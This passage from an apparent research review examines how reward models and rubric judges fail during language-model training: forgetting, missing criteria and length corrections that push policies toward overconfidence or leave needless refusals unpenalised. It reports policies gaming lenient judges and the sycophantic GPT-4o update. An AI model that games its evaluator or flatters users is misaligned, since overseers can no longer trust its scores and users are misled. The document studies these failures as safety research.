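The scorer needs a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness to keep the policy's helpfulness from falling, so partial forgetting can also do harm. If later training cuts the weight from 0.6 to 0.3, the scorer still scores the more helpful of two equally harmless responses higher, but the policy becomes less helpful. If helpfulness and harmlessness were uncorrelated, the blind scorer in the third row would leave helpfulness unchanged.

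Training the policy with the inverted scorer lowers helpfulness as much as training with the blind one, but raises harmlessness less. The inverted scorer learned from noisy measurements of harmlessness, and the policy exploits the noise. If each response has its own fixed measurement error, apparent harmlessness rises by 2.0, of which about 0.8 is error.

The relationship between two real qualities can change as one of them increases. Lengthening an answer from a sentence to a paragraph may make it more accurate, but lengthening it from one page to five may add mistakes. A policy rewarded for length could therefore become more accurate at first and less accurate later.

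### When a neglected quality has to fall

With a very small $\beta$, the formula predicts enormous changes, which no real policy could make. At some point, it runs out of room to improve one quality without giving up another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse what happens then. They make four main assumptions:

- People value $L$ attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better.
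- The score rises with some of these attributes and ignores the rest.
- All the attributes draw on a shared budget, so at the limit, raising one means lowering another.
- The optimiser keeps going until the score approaches its highest feasible value.

Their first theorem is that if the process settles, every attribute left out of the objective ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the optimiser could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes.

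That outcome isn't always bad, so a second theorem gives the conditions under which the true value falls below any chosen level. An ignored attribute must be able to fall far enough, and a large enough change in any direction must be infeasible or undesirable. Formally, the set of feasible states above any given level of value must be compact.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. If none of them can go below zero and they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, the total is 16. Optimising a score that counts only the first two raises the total at first, to the best possible 20 when all four are 5. Further optimisation then lowers the total to about 14.1, with the four at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0.

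The theorem shows how an evaluator that ignores a quality can do harm even if that quality wasn't negatively correlated with the score at the start. It is less clear how well the assumptions fit language models. Accuracy and politeness needn't compete, since a sentence can be both correct and polite. A policy may also start well below its limit, and developers usually stop training long before the score reaches its maximum.

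Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that it helps to stop the optimiser from altering the ignored attributes, though this is hard when nobody has listed them. They prove that it also helps to keep updating the score. In the example, revenue and engagement are the right attributes to reward until all four reach 5, after which diversity and well-being matter more.

### Credit for content that isn't there

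A policy can raise its rubric score without improving, either by getting the judge to credit it for criteria its responses don't meet, or by meeting the criteria while getting worse at something the rubric leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes these two problems. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models then applied the same rubrics to the same responses, so any difference in the scores came from the judges.

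GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, compared with 92% in both fields for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini erred mostly by being too lenient. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in medicine when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

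The increase could have happened without the policy learning to fool the judge. Once a policy has learned most of what it can, few of its new credits are genuine, so the judge's random errors make up a larger share of them. But the policy's measured quality also fell. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations, the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the stronger judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

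The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. Three kinds were about equally common:

- The criterion had several parts, and the response met only some of them.
- The judge treated something unstated as if the response had said it.
- The response mentioned the right topic or a related idea, but not the specific claim.

The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

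In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested more directly whether judges notice missing content. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had a language model delete the content the criterion required, leaving generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When they deleted generic statements instead, the two judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. The required content had only a modest effect on either judge's verdict. Because training compares responses to the same prompt, one undeserved credit can lift a response from below the average for that prompt to above it, and the policy then learns to write more like that response.

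Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the turning point without a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and measured the probability the same policy assigned to those answers *without* the rubric. This probability rises as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's score kept rising until training was nearly over, so it did not show when to stop.

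### Qualities missing from the rubric

A stronger judge can't reward a quality that the rubric leaves out. In the medical run that used the stronger training judge, a panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4%. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7.

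| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain much of this pattern. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Less than 9% was on criteria that rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses also became almost three times as long.

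However, the judges' instructions in the comparison without the rubric favoured the untrained policy's short answers. The researchers told the judges to rate conciseness, relevance and factual correctness separately before giving an overall score. They also said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate response.

The fall in factual correctness probably means that the trained policy made more false claims per answer, but it is weak evidence that each claim had become less reliable. The rating scale counted errors, so a response with five or more false claims got the lowest rating however many claims it made. Among responses to the same prompt, those that satisfied more of the "containing" criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, but not a higher proportion of incorrect claims.

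The same policy's overall rating fell much less on HealthBench prompts, from 4.64 to 4.41. Each configuration also had only one training run.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar decline with three runs per method. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench. The score on each prompt's own rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on criteria written by practising physicians, which training never used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria include whether the response states clearly that the user needs emergency care. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

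Length alone doesn't explain the decline, since cutting the answers by 42% left the physicians' score unchanged. The researchers also checked what the reward responds to. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases in ways that imitated trained policies, and recorded how much each edit changed the reward:

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 |
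| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

A paraphrase that kept the meaning changed the reward by about 1 point, so the reward hardly depended on the most important advice. This matches the policy's decline on the physicians' criteria, which supports the third claim in the chain. However, the researchers modelled the edits on what trained policies do, so the test helps explain the decline but did not predict it.

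The study attributes the loss to the way the rubric adds up separate points, which lets a policy make up for a missed emergency with easy extras. It disputes that missing criteria are the main cause. Grouping the same criteria so that they had to be met together recovered a third of the loss. Adding up points therefore caused some of the loss, but most of it remained, so the criteria themselves may also be at fault.

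The harm didn't appear in every kind of task either. The researchers trained separate policies for other kinds of task and had two judges from different model families compare them with the untrained model, without a rubric. In medicine, both judges usually preferred the untrained model. In writing, they chose the trained policy at least 98% of the time. In science, the result depended on the judge, as one almost always preferred the trained policy and the other almost always preferred the untrained model.

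Conventional reward models have the same problem. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), the policy's benchmark performance improved and then declined, while its reward-model score kept rising. This happened both when the policy wrote single replies and when it held conversations with a simulated user, and it learned some of the same habits in both settings, such as asking several questions at once.

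### Falling scores inside a rising total

A quality can also suffer when the rubric includes it but gives it little weight. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on chat rubrics and sorted the criteria into five groups: instruction-following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. The total score kept rising, but the score for communication style stalled.

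The groups overlap, so the researchers also removed the part of each group's score that the preceding groups could predict. The remainder fell for both communication style and factual reliability. This is only indirect evidence of decline, because if the scores for factual reliability rose more slowly than the other scores predicted, the remainder would fall even though the responses had become more reliable.

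The evidence on conciseness is more direct. The criteria about conciseness made up a third of the weight for communication style, and the score on them fell steadily. The judge penalised long answers throughout, but the policy gained more from adding material than it lost for being wordy.

Their remedy is to make each group count equally. For every prompt, the policy writes eight responses, and the method compares them separately within each group of criteria:

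$$\hat{A}_{i,d} = \frac{r_{i,d} - \mu_d}{\sigma_d}$$

Here $r_{i,d}$ is response $i$'s score on group $d$, and $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores. The method averages these values over the groups that the prompt's rubric covers. If there were only two responses, one scoring better on instruction-following and the other on style, they would tie even if the rubric gave instruction-following four times the weight.

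*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria at each training step and scores every response to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. This is meant to stop a trick for satisfying one criterion from reliably raising the reward.

Xia and colleagues compared the two methods on four benchmarks. The table gives average scores late in training, from steps 400 to 600, when reward hacking tends to appear.

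| Training reward | Chat (Arena-Hard) | Research questions (ResearchQA) | Hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Health (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 61.8 | 60.7 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary rubric | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| Rubric Dropout, 30% | 68.7 | 81.8 | 43.9 | 55.5 |
| Rubric Dropout, 50% | 69.5 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
| Equal groups | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

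Both methods beat the ordinary rubric on every benchmark, and equal groups did best, though only barely on health. The policy trained with the ordinary rubric still finished well above its starting point. Its chat score peaked at 70.8 and then fell, so the "hacking" in this experiment erased about 3 points of a 9-point gain.

Giving the groups equal influence slowed the growth in response length but did not stop it. Between steps 400 and 600, average response length on the chat benchmark grew from 3,279 to 4,496, compared with 3,744 to 5,180 for the ordinary rubric. The method also overrides the developer's weights, which is a problem if brevity was meant to count for less than safety. It cannot balance a quality that no criterion covers, because that quality has no group.

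### How much does Rubric Dropout help?

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each model on unfamiliar prompts. With the ordinary medical rubrics, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising and reached 72%.

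The benefit of dropping criteria was clearest in science. With the ordinary rubrics, the largest model's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Dropping about half of the criteria reduced the fall to 16.4 points, so most of the decline remained.

In medicine, the gains were small enough that chance could explain them. The largest, 3.0 points, came from the 4-billion-parameter model, whose late score was 23.2% with the ordinary rubrics and 26.2% with half of the criteria dropped. This was the only medical setting in which the researchers ran dropout twice, and the other run showed no gain, scoring 23.1%.

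The largest model scored slightly lower with 60% of the criteria dropped than with none dropped, probably because too few remained to cover everything that mattered.

Near-duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If three criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried removing similar criteria as a block, which raised the score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in their comparisons. The 2.8-point gain comes from the same medical setting and is measured against the weaker of the two ordinary dropout runs. The block version scored no higher than the better run.

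A more basic limit of dropout is that it can't restore a criterion the evaluator has lost, because a criterion with zero weight still has zero weight however many others dropout removes. Averaged over many random selections, dropout only multiplies the difference between two responses' total scores by a constant, which the training method then cancels out. It also adds noise, which is largest when a response's advantage depends on a single criterion.

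Updating the rubric, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem suggests, can add criteria it was missing. *RARE* (2026) revises its rubrics while training a model to write scripts. As training went on, all eight responses to a prompt earned full credit on more of the original criteria, so those criteria no longer distinguished the responses. The researchers also continued training from each of three checkpoints for 20 steps, once with the old rubric and once with a revised one. The revised rubric led to better scripts each time. Twenty steps are too few to show whether updating prevents a decline late in training, and a revision made to fix one problem may introduce another.

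### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model that millions of people then used in ChatGPT, more sycophantic, a quality that OpenAI hadn't measured. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It reached users on April 24 and 25, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28.

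OpenAI says that the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks helped weaken the primary reward signal, and that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses.

A new reward can reverse the effect of an old one without changing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary reward subtracts 0.4 points for each unit of flattery and the thumbs reward adds 0.6. If the primary reward makes up 80% of the total, each unit of flattery lowers the policy's combined reward by 0.2 points. If its share falls to 50%, each unit raises the combined reward by 0.1 points. The reversal happens once the primary reward's share drops below 60%.

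*The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a similar sensitivity in a controlled experiment. The experiment used separate reward models for safety, human values and general prompts to train a 72-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. With the same data and mixture, a slight change to one of the three reward models caused a large change in the trained policy.

The ChatGPT case fits the third claim in the chain fairly well, since the policy apparently learned a behaviour that the combined reward no longer discouraged enough. It doesn't fit the first claim, because OpenAI says only that the primary reward model's signal had less influence, not that the reward model had lost any ability to recognise flattery.

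The cause is also uncertain. The update changed how the model used memory and fresh data too, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the thumbs reward. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised changes to both training techniques and system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem for much the same reason the reward did. None of the tests that decided the release tracked sycophancy. The update did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

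### Has anyone tested the whole chain?

No published experiment with language models seems to include all three steps: training an evaluator on one criterion and then another, confirming that it can no longer judge the first, and showing that a policy trained against it gets worse on that first criterion.

The sequential DPO experiments by Bhandari and colleagues come closest in one respect to testing whether a model exploits what its evaluator misses, because the same model is both evaluator and policy. But Bhandari and colleagues measured how the model ranked existing responses, not whether the responses it wrote had become more harmful.

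In their robotics experiments, Marta and colleagues also trained policies with the reward model that had forgotten much of its original task, and those policies did badly on that task. They did badly because the reward model no longer gave them enough guidance, not because they had learned to exploit what it missed. A language model usually starts with the relevant ability, so it might keep much of its accuracy even if the evaluator stopped rewarding accuracy.

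The rubric experiments have the opposite limitation. They show policies getting worse on qualities that the reward neglects, but the gaps came from rubrics written by people or language models, not from training that made the judges stop assessing a criterion.

To close the gap, researchers could train one reward model on accuracy and then harmlessness, and another on the same pairs mixed together. They would test how well each judges accuracy on pairs that differ only in accuracy, then train a copy of the same policy against each and count factual errors per claim and per answer. They would need to compare the policies at the same distance from the reference policy, because an evaluator with larger margins will move a policy further for the same $\beta$. Repeating each training run several times would also help, because the two runs of Rubric Dropout differed so much.

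Before using an existing evaluator, a developer can run a check that takes fewer resources. The policy writes several responses to each of a few hundred questions with known answers, and the developer tests whether the evaluator scores the less accurate ones higher. If it does, the formula for the best-scoring policy predicts that training will lower accuracy. The developer would need to repeat the check during training, because the policy's responses change and a correlation between score and accuracy that starts out harmless can turn negative.

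## Does correcting one fault in an evaluator open another?

A developer who finds that an evaluator favours long answers will usually correct that fault, train a new policy, then find and correct the next fault. This resembles sequential training, since each repair targets one quality and builds on the last. The risk is also similar, because another quality may get worse while the developer is watching length.

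Lamparth and colleagues call it *reward bias substitution* when a correction removes one bias from the score and training on the corrected score then pushes the policy toward another. In their main experiment, a penalty for long answers made a policy less accurate on factual questions.

### Taking one feature out of the score

A *feature* is any property of a response that a developer can express as a number, such as its length or how confident it sounds. A feature is *spurious* if the average true quality of responses doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed.

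The correction starts from the evaluator's linear reliance on each feature, the fitted weights described earlier. The developer calculates them on a fixed collection of responses, the *audit set*:

$$g = \left(\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]\right)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi\, r]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of a response's features, $r$ is its score, $g_i$ is the reliance on feature $i$, and the averages run over the audit set. A *single-axis correction* reduces the reliance on one feature, in the simplest case by subtracting that feature's contribution:

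$$r' = r - g_i\,\phi_i$$

On the audit set, the reliance on feature $i$ is now zero, and the reliance on every other feature is the same as before.

Suppose an evaluator's score is 0.5 times length, plus 0.3 times confidence, plus 1.0 times correctness, and each feature has a variance of 1 in the reference policy's responses. Longer answers tend to be less confident, so length has a correlation of −0.4 with confidence. Length has a correlation of 0.2 with correctness, and confidence and correctness are uncorrelated. The table shows what happens when the developer removes length from the score, with $\beta = 0.5$. The policy's averages are relative to the reference policy's.

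| Feature | Weight before | Weight after | Policy's average before | Policy's average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.5 | 0 | +1.16 | +0.16 |
| Confidence | 0.3 | 0.3 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| Correctness | 1.0 | 1.0 | +2.20 | +2.00 |

The answers get much shorter, as the developer wanted, but they also become more confident and less often correct. The evaluator treats confidence the same way as before, but it no longer rewards length. That reward had kept confidence down because longer answers hedge more.

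Lamparth and colleagues describe the effect as optimisation pressure moving from one feature to another. In this simple case, it might be more accurate to say that the reward for length had been holding confidence down, because confidence would rise by the same 0.4 even if the evaluator gave it no weight. Whether confidence rises or falls depends on how it correlates with length. If longer answers were more confident, removing the reward for length would make the policy less confident.

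### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters as the evaluator. For every 100 tokens in a response, the researchers subtracted λ points from its score, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They trained four policies at each setting, with different random seeds, for 600 steps.

They then asked each policy 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, to be answered in its own words, and had it state the probability that each answer was right. They also tested each policy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

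| Measure | Untrained | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The last row gives the chance that a right answer received a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that stated confidence did not help tell them apart. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage. A developer who tested only with multiple-choice questions would have missed the damage.

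The gap between the policy's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points. Calling this "overconfidence" is accurate but slightly misleading, because accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by only 4.

The size of the penalty matters too. Training without a penalty had lengthened responses from 192 to 204 tokens, and the lighter penalty (λ = 4) brought them down to slightly below 192. Accuracy fell at that setting, but by little enough that it could be chance. The heavier penalty (λ = 8) did clear harm, but it also made responses much shorter than the untrained model's, so the harm looks partly like the result of overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear result at λ = 4 to having only four seeds. They may be right, since accuracy, confidence and calibration all moved in the same direction as at λ = 8. But results also seem to have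 varied a good deal between runs at λ = 8, where the 95% interval for accuracy stretches from 29% to 52%.

A length penalty may make responses more confident because hedging takes words. The reward model may also contribute, since other studies the researchers cite found that reward models give higher scores to responses that state higher confidence, and can score a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure hedging or refusals, or test whether the reward model's scoring of confidence caused the change. They used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

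They also looked for a link between length and sycophancy in existing data. Eight chat models had responded to Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by other users to be in the wrong. Across 14,375 responses, those that endorsed the poster's behaviour were on average about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore favour sycophantic responses.

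However, when the same models gave separate one-word verdicts on each post, those verdicts had no reliable link to the length of the response. The length penalty in the training experiment also had no clear effect on sycophancy, measured by how often a policy abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it. When two features are correlated in existing responses, both are worth measuring, but correcting one won't necessarily change the other.

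### Corrections that pass their own test

A correction can also fail on the very feature it targets. Lamparth and colleagues tested two published length corrections on five reward models:

- *Post-hoc reward calibration* fits a smooth curve of score against length over many responses, then subtracts the curve from the scores.
- *Mechanistic reward shaping* finds a direction in the reward model's last layer that separates long responses from short ones to the same prompt, then removes that direction.

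A small language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The researchers measured the correlation between score and length both across all responses and among the 64 responses to a single prompt. Only the correlation within a prompt can affect which response is picked, because the reward model only compares responses to the same prompt.

On a set of general chat prompts, calibration cut the average size of the pooled correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size of the correlation within prompts rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. This can happen if some prompts attract both longer answers and higher scores. That difference between prompts then appears in the fitted curve as a preference for length, and subtracting the curve penalises the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

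The table shows the correlation within prompts, followed by the length-adjusted win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the corrected model's pick to the original model's. A win rate of 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Original correlation | After calibration | After shaping | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
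| Allen Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration made three reward models that mildly preferred longer answers prefer shorter ones. Shaping moved every correlation with length toward zero and improved the picks of four reward models, but it also produced the largest loss in the table. The Allen model already slightly preferred shorter answers, so it had no preference for longer ones to correct.

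Most of the changes in win rate are small. Three of the researchers also helped develop the shaping method, and they ran calibration at a default setting without tuning it for each reward model, so the comparison may favor shaping. The comparison shows that a pooled test can miss a failed correction. It measured only length, so it doesn't show that the bias moved to another feature.

### Why a fixed test set can't settle it

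Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction to an evaluator by comparing a policy trained against the original evaluator with one trained against the corrected version.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

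They prove that no score computed on a fixed audit set can always tell a successful correction from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection. The argument has four premises:

1. The developer chooses the audit set without reference to the policy that will later be trained.
2. The score may use anything measured on that set, including every feature, the evaluator's scores before and after the correction, and even the true quality of each response.
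3. Training takes the policy to the best solution of the standard objective, which depends on the reference policy as well as on the evaluator.
4. Features can be correlated differently in the reference policy's responses than in the audit set.

The proof needs only one example. Let the evaluator's score be length plus confidence plus true quality, and let the three be uncorrelated in the audit set. The correction removes length. Now take four reference policies that differ only in how length correlates with the other two features. With $\beta = 1$, the correction has these effects:

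| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit set, the evaluator and the correction are the same in all four rows, so any score computed from them is the same too. Adding prompts or features to the audit set doesn't help, because the missing information is about the policy.

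A test that uses no information about the policy can't show which of four policies the developer will train. This matters because developers often judge corrections by accuracy on benchmarks of fixed response pairs.

Those benchmarks can still be useful despite the theorem, which shows that some reference policies will defeat them but not how often this happens in practice. In a study of ten reward models, cited in the paper, benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the responses the models picked and 0.61 with the quality of policies trained against them, as judged by other reward models.

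The fourth premise can also fail. If the audit set consists of the reference policy's own responses, the developer can reweight them by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the trained policy would do. That estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

The classification is also odd in that it counts *any* change in another spurious feature as a substitution. In the second row, the policy gains quality and becomes less confident, which a developer worried about overconfidence might welcome.

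### Testing the policies instead

The matching positive result is that a developer can always identify the outcome by measuring true quality and every other spurious feature in both trained policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those measurements are what define the outcomes. The practical difficulty is in making them. The recommended procedure is roughly as follows:

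1. Train a policy briefly against the original evaluator and another against the corrected one, starting from the same model. Picking the best of several responses is a cheaper substitute.
2. Measure quality in a way that doesn't depend on the evaluator, such as by grading answers to factual questions.
3. Measure features that the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
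4. Report how widely the evaluator's scores spread before and after the correction, because a change of scale alone can alter the policy.
5. Repeat the test with a starting model from a different family.
6. If quality has fallen, try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them beats no correction at all, the full version was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed something useful.
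7. Fit the correction on a second audit set and see whether the outcome changes.

The last step matters when the evaluator's response to a feature isn't linear. In one of the paper's simulations, shifting the audit set's average on the targeted feature changed the measured reliance from 1.0 to −1.4. The correction fitted on one audit set lowered true quality, while the correction fitted on the other raised it.

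The procedure can only rule out a shift to a feature on the developer's list. A longer list covers more possibilities but also produces more false alarms. With ten independent features and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a correction that changed none of them would still appear to have changed at least one about 40% of the time. Developers would need to decide in advance how large a change matters, or correct for the number of tests.

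Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, and conclude that none reports enough evidence to show that a correction succeeded. In five of the works, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests of calibration and shaping. In a third, the original researchers described the drop as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was.

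Twelve more works reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to show whether correcting one fault had opened another. The remaining thirteen did not isolate how the correction affected policy quality.

The conclusion seems fair by the paper's own standard, but that standard is demanding, and failing to meet it doesn't show that a correction did harm. Of the twelve works with better policies, three tracked length, and one of those also tracked refusals of harmless requests, which rose by less than one percentage point. The other nine are harder to judge because they improved on overall measures, which can miss specific damage. MMLU, for example, looked fine in the experiment where TriviaQA accuracy collapsed. None of the 30 works measured confidence in the trained policy.

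### When the correction retrains the evaluator

Subtracting a penalty leaves the evaluator itself unchanged. Other methods retrain it, which could strengthen its reliance on another feature.

Image classification provides a precedent. As Lamparth and colleagues summarise it, *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (2023) found that training a classifier to ignore one known shortcut made it rely more on an unlabelled one. The classifier still improved on images where neither shortcut worked.

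Gradient starvation may explain this, since a pair that already has a large margin because of length has little influence on training. If a correction removes the part of the margin that came from length, the pair regains its influence, and training strengthens whatever else predicts the label, which could be accuracy or a confident tone.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, report a correction of this kind with no obvious side effects. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network to predict its scores from response length alone. The network can fit a curve, and they found that scores rose steeply with length for short responses, then levelled off, and sometimes fell slightly for very long ones. They then retrain the reward model with the usual preference loss plus a penalty on the correlation between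 its scores and the network's predictions, updating the network as the reward model changes.

The corrected reward model became less accurate on pairs where the better response was longer and more accurate where it was shorter. Zhao and colleagues argue that a successful correction should have this effect. The longer response was better in 58% of their test pairs, so an evaluator could reach that accuracy by always choosing the longer one.

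According to the survey of 30 works, overall accuracy changed by less than one point, and the trained policies wrote shorter answers that won more length-adjusted comparisons in all seven settings. They also did better on tests of conversation and instruction-following. But the study did not measure confidence, sycophancy or any other bias in the trained policies, so it can't rule out that they shifted to one of those biases.

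### Changing the weight of the training data

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, correct the training data instead of the score. For each preference pair, they estimate how giving it more weight would change the reward model's loss on part of a benchmark. This estimate is called the pair's *susceptibility*:

$$\chi_j = -\text{Cov}\left[\phi,\; \ell_j - L\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the loss on that part of the benchmark, $\ell_j$ is the loss on pair $j$, and $L$ is the average training loss. The covariance is taken over many slightly altered copies of the trained model. If copies that do better on pair $j$ also tend to do better on that part of the benchmark, giving that pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss.

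The benchmark was RM-Bench, which has three levels of difficulty. On easy pairs, the correct response is the longer or more heavily formatted one. On normal pairs the styles match, and on hard pairs the wrong response has the more elaborate style. The researchers calculated a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs, intended to raise the loss on the benchmark's easy pairs and lower it on the others. About 5% of the weights were negative, so the researchers swapped the labels on those training pairs. They then retrained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on the reweighted data, using five random seeds.

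Accuracy on hard pairs rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while overall accuracy barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, it fell from 77.4% to 76.0%. Those figures suggest a clean correction, but the results for safety prompts that the model *should* answer show otherwise:

| Pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 96.3% | 52.2% |
| Normal | 92.2% | 75.4% |
| Hard | 74.9% | 89.1% |

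Some loss of accuracy on easy pairs was planned, since the evaluator was supposed to stop using style as a clue. But accuracy fell by 44 points on those pairs, far more than intended, and by 17 points on normal pairs.

The researchers traced the damage to a small class of training pairs in which a full answer beats a short refusal. The method tended to give these pairs less weight because they look like examples of length bias, but an evaluator also learns from them that refusing a reasonable request is bad. The researchers confirmed this explanation by experimenting with the pairs. In this case, correcting a preference for length made the evaluator less likely to penalize needless refusals, the same fault that appeared in reward models trained only on harmlessness.

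They then set a separate target for each kind of prompt. Accuracy on hard pairs rose by 10.2 points instead of 14.2, and overall accuracy on RM-Bench now improved by 1.7 points. But the loss on RewardBench 2 grew from 1.4 to 4.3 points. The method had used RM-Bench to choose the weights, so the gain there is weaker evidence about the evaluator's general accuracy than the loss on RewardBench 2. Wang, Donoway and Murfet did not train a policy against either version, so it is unknown whether one would learn to refuse harmless requests.

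## Does training on all criteria together prevent the problem?

Training an evaluator on helpfulness and harmlessness at the same time prevents the most extreme failures, because there is no later stage in which it could forget the criterion it learned first. But a jointly trained evaluator can still give a criterion too little influence, and so can the step that adds several scores into one reward.

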